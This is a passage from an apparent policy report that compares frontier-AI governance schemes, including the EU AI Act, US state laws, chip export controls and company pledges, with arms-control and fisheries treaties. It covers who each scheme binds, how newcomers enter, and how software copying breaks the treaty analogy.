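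The European column has no "not bound" cell, which fits CSIS's finding that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any American state law. European coverage is weakest for models that never reach the market. Kaplan's December disclosure included three unreleased Anthropic models, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the latest, from November, as a marked step up from Fable 5.2. The accord's promise to monitor models during training applies to that model. California's duties on internal use apply only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, and the European Act may not apply while Anthropic keeps it unreleased.

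The chip column is almost the reverse of the accord column. It is also the only column that depends on what a developer can buy instead of what it has promised, so the restrictions bind developers less as alternatives become available. Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia processors and an unnamed second supplier, according to James (2026) in a Tom's Hardware report on K3's launch. 01Founder's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors, though shortages in manufacturing, memory and packaging still limit the supply. The gap in computing capacity is still wide. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

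### The ten cases side by side

CSIS compared nine frameworks for frontier AI, from state bills to the Seoul text, and found that they agree developers should write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them. They disagree about which developers should have to do this. The next table compares all ten cases from the earlier sections on that question. Two of the cases, published models and government laboratories, aren't schemes, but someone still decides what the rules cover.

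| Case | What it binds | Who draws the line | How the line moves | How newcomers enter | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Named companies | Whoever writes the invitation | New signatures | By signing | Criticism at most |
| American state laws | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with high revenue | Legislators | A new law | Automatically, with their first large run | Nothing |
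| EU AI Act | Providers of models in the EU | Legislators, then the Commission | Commission rules and designations | Automatically, on supplying a model | Loss of the EU market if they don't comply |
| Chip controls | Sellers of chips | The US Commerce Department | New rules and listings | Officials add them | No fast chips without a licence |
| Published models | Users, through licence terms | The developer | A new licence with each release | By downloading | Nothing |
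| Government laboratories | Agencies, through internal rules | Their own government | Internal review, partly secret | Their government sets them up | No way to check |
| Arms control treaties | States | Negotiating governments | Amendments, which are rare | By ratifying, sometimes in a lower class | Trade limits under some treaties |
| Fisheries agreements | States and the ships they register | Members of the regional body | New catch limits every year or few years | By joining, usually for leftover quota | Blacklists and refused imports |
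| Pacing proposals | Frontier companies, then governments | Companies, later an agency | New capability thresholds | On reaching a threshold | Export controls, for China |
| Draft halt treaty | States, and through them chips, training and research | The United States and China | Agreement between those two | By joining and accepting inspectors | No chips, then sanctions, then force |

The fisheries bodies adjust their limits most often, because the stock changes and members meet regularly to divide it. The Commission can also adjust the AI Act's threshold, but apparently hasn't done so yet.

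### Devices that no AI scheme in force has

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, a government that stays out loses trade and can get it back by joining. The chip controls also cut off trade but offer no way to regain it. Moonshot can't get a licence for Blackwell processors by passing a safety test or admitting an inspector, so the controls give it no reason to do either. Europe lets a developer back into its market once the developer complies, but Europe is only one market.

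Treaties also have a clause that says when restraint begins. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by three named states and any 40 others, so each government knew whose ratification it was waiting for. AI companies that say they would pause if others did have no such clause. The Future of Life Institute found that their calls for a joint pause don't define what would start it, what would end it or who would decide. The test ban treaty shows the risk of naming too many states, but the companies' condition has the same weakness and includes no list that anyone could shorten.

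The Arctic agreement bound ten parties before any of them had started fishing, but none of the five AI schemes in force forbids a capability that no developer has yet.

Fisheries bodies also require papers that follow each load of fish from the ship to the importer. The nearest equivalent for AI is still a proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have each company log every job on its processors, with the hours used, the model and the purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, a company would cut the share of its computing used for research on stronger models from 66% to 20%. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Such a log would help fill the unknown cells in the state-law column, though only for companies that keep it honestly.

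### Where the likeness fails

Software can be copied, unlike missiles or fish. The United States and the Soviet Union permanently destroyed missiles under the INF Treaty, but nobody can recall the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have downloaded. While a state that leaves a fisheries agreement has only its own ships to fish with, a state that leaves an AI agreement starts from the best model anyone has published.

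Copying also has an advantage for the members of an agreement. When a fifth country joins a fishery, its quota comes out of the other four's catch, so founders resist newcomers. Members of an AI agreement could give a newcomer access to a strong model and still have it themselves, though they would have to supply the computing needed to run it. They would therefore give up less by making a generous entry offer than the tuna commission's members did, as long as the model isn't dangerous in the newcomer's hands.

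The other difference is that states sign treaties, while most of the developers in the table are companies. Governments can agree with each other to restrain themselves, but companies that do so risk an antitrust case. Companies also change owners, as xAI did, and they keep important figures secret, whereas inspectors or satellites could count the missiles covered by a treaty. Some of this information may become public. 未尽研究 reports that DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Moonshot may list in Hong Kong this year. Listed companies have to publish their revenue and main owners, though not their training compute.

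Fisheries negotiators dealt with private shipowners by making each state answerable for the ships that fly its flag. An AI agreement could similarly make each government answerable for the developers based in its country, which would cover Moonshot and Amazon without either having to sign. Governments can act quickly on their own developers when they choose to, as the United States did in June 2026 with its export order on Anthropic's newest models.
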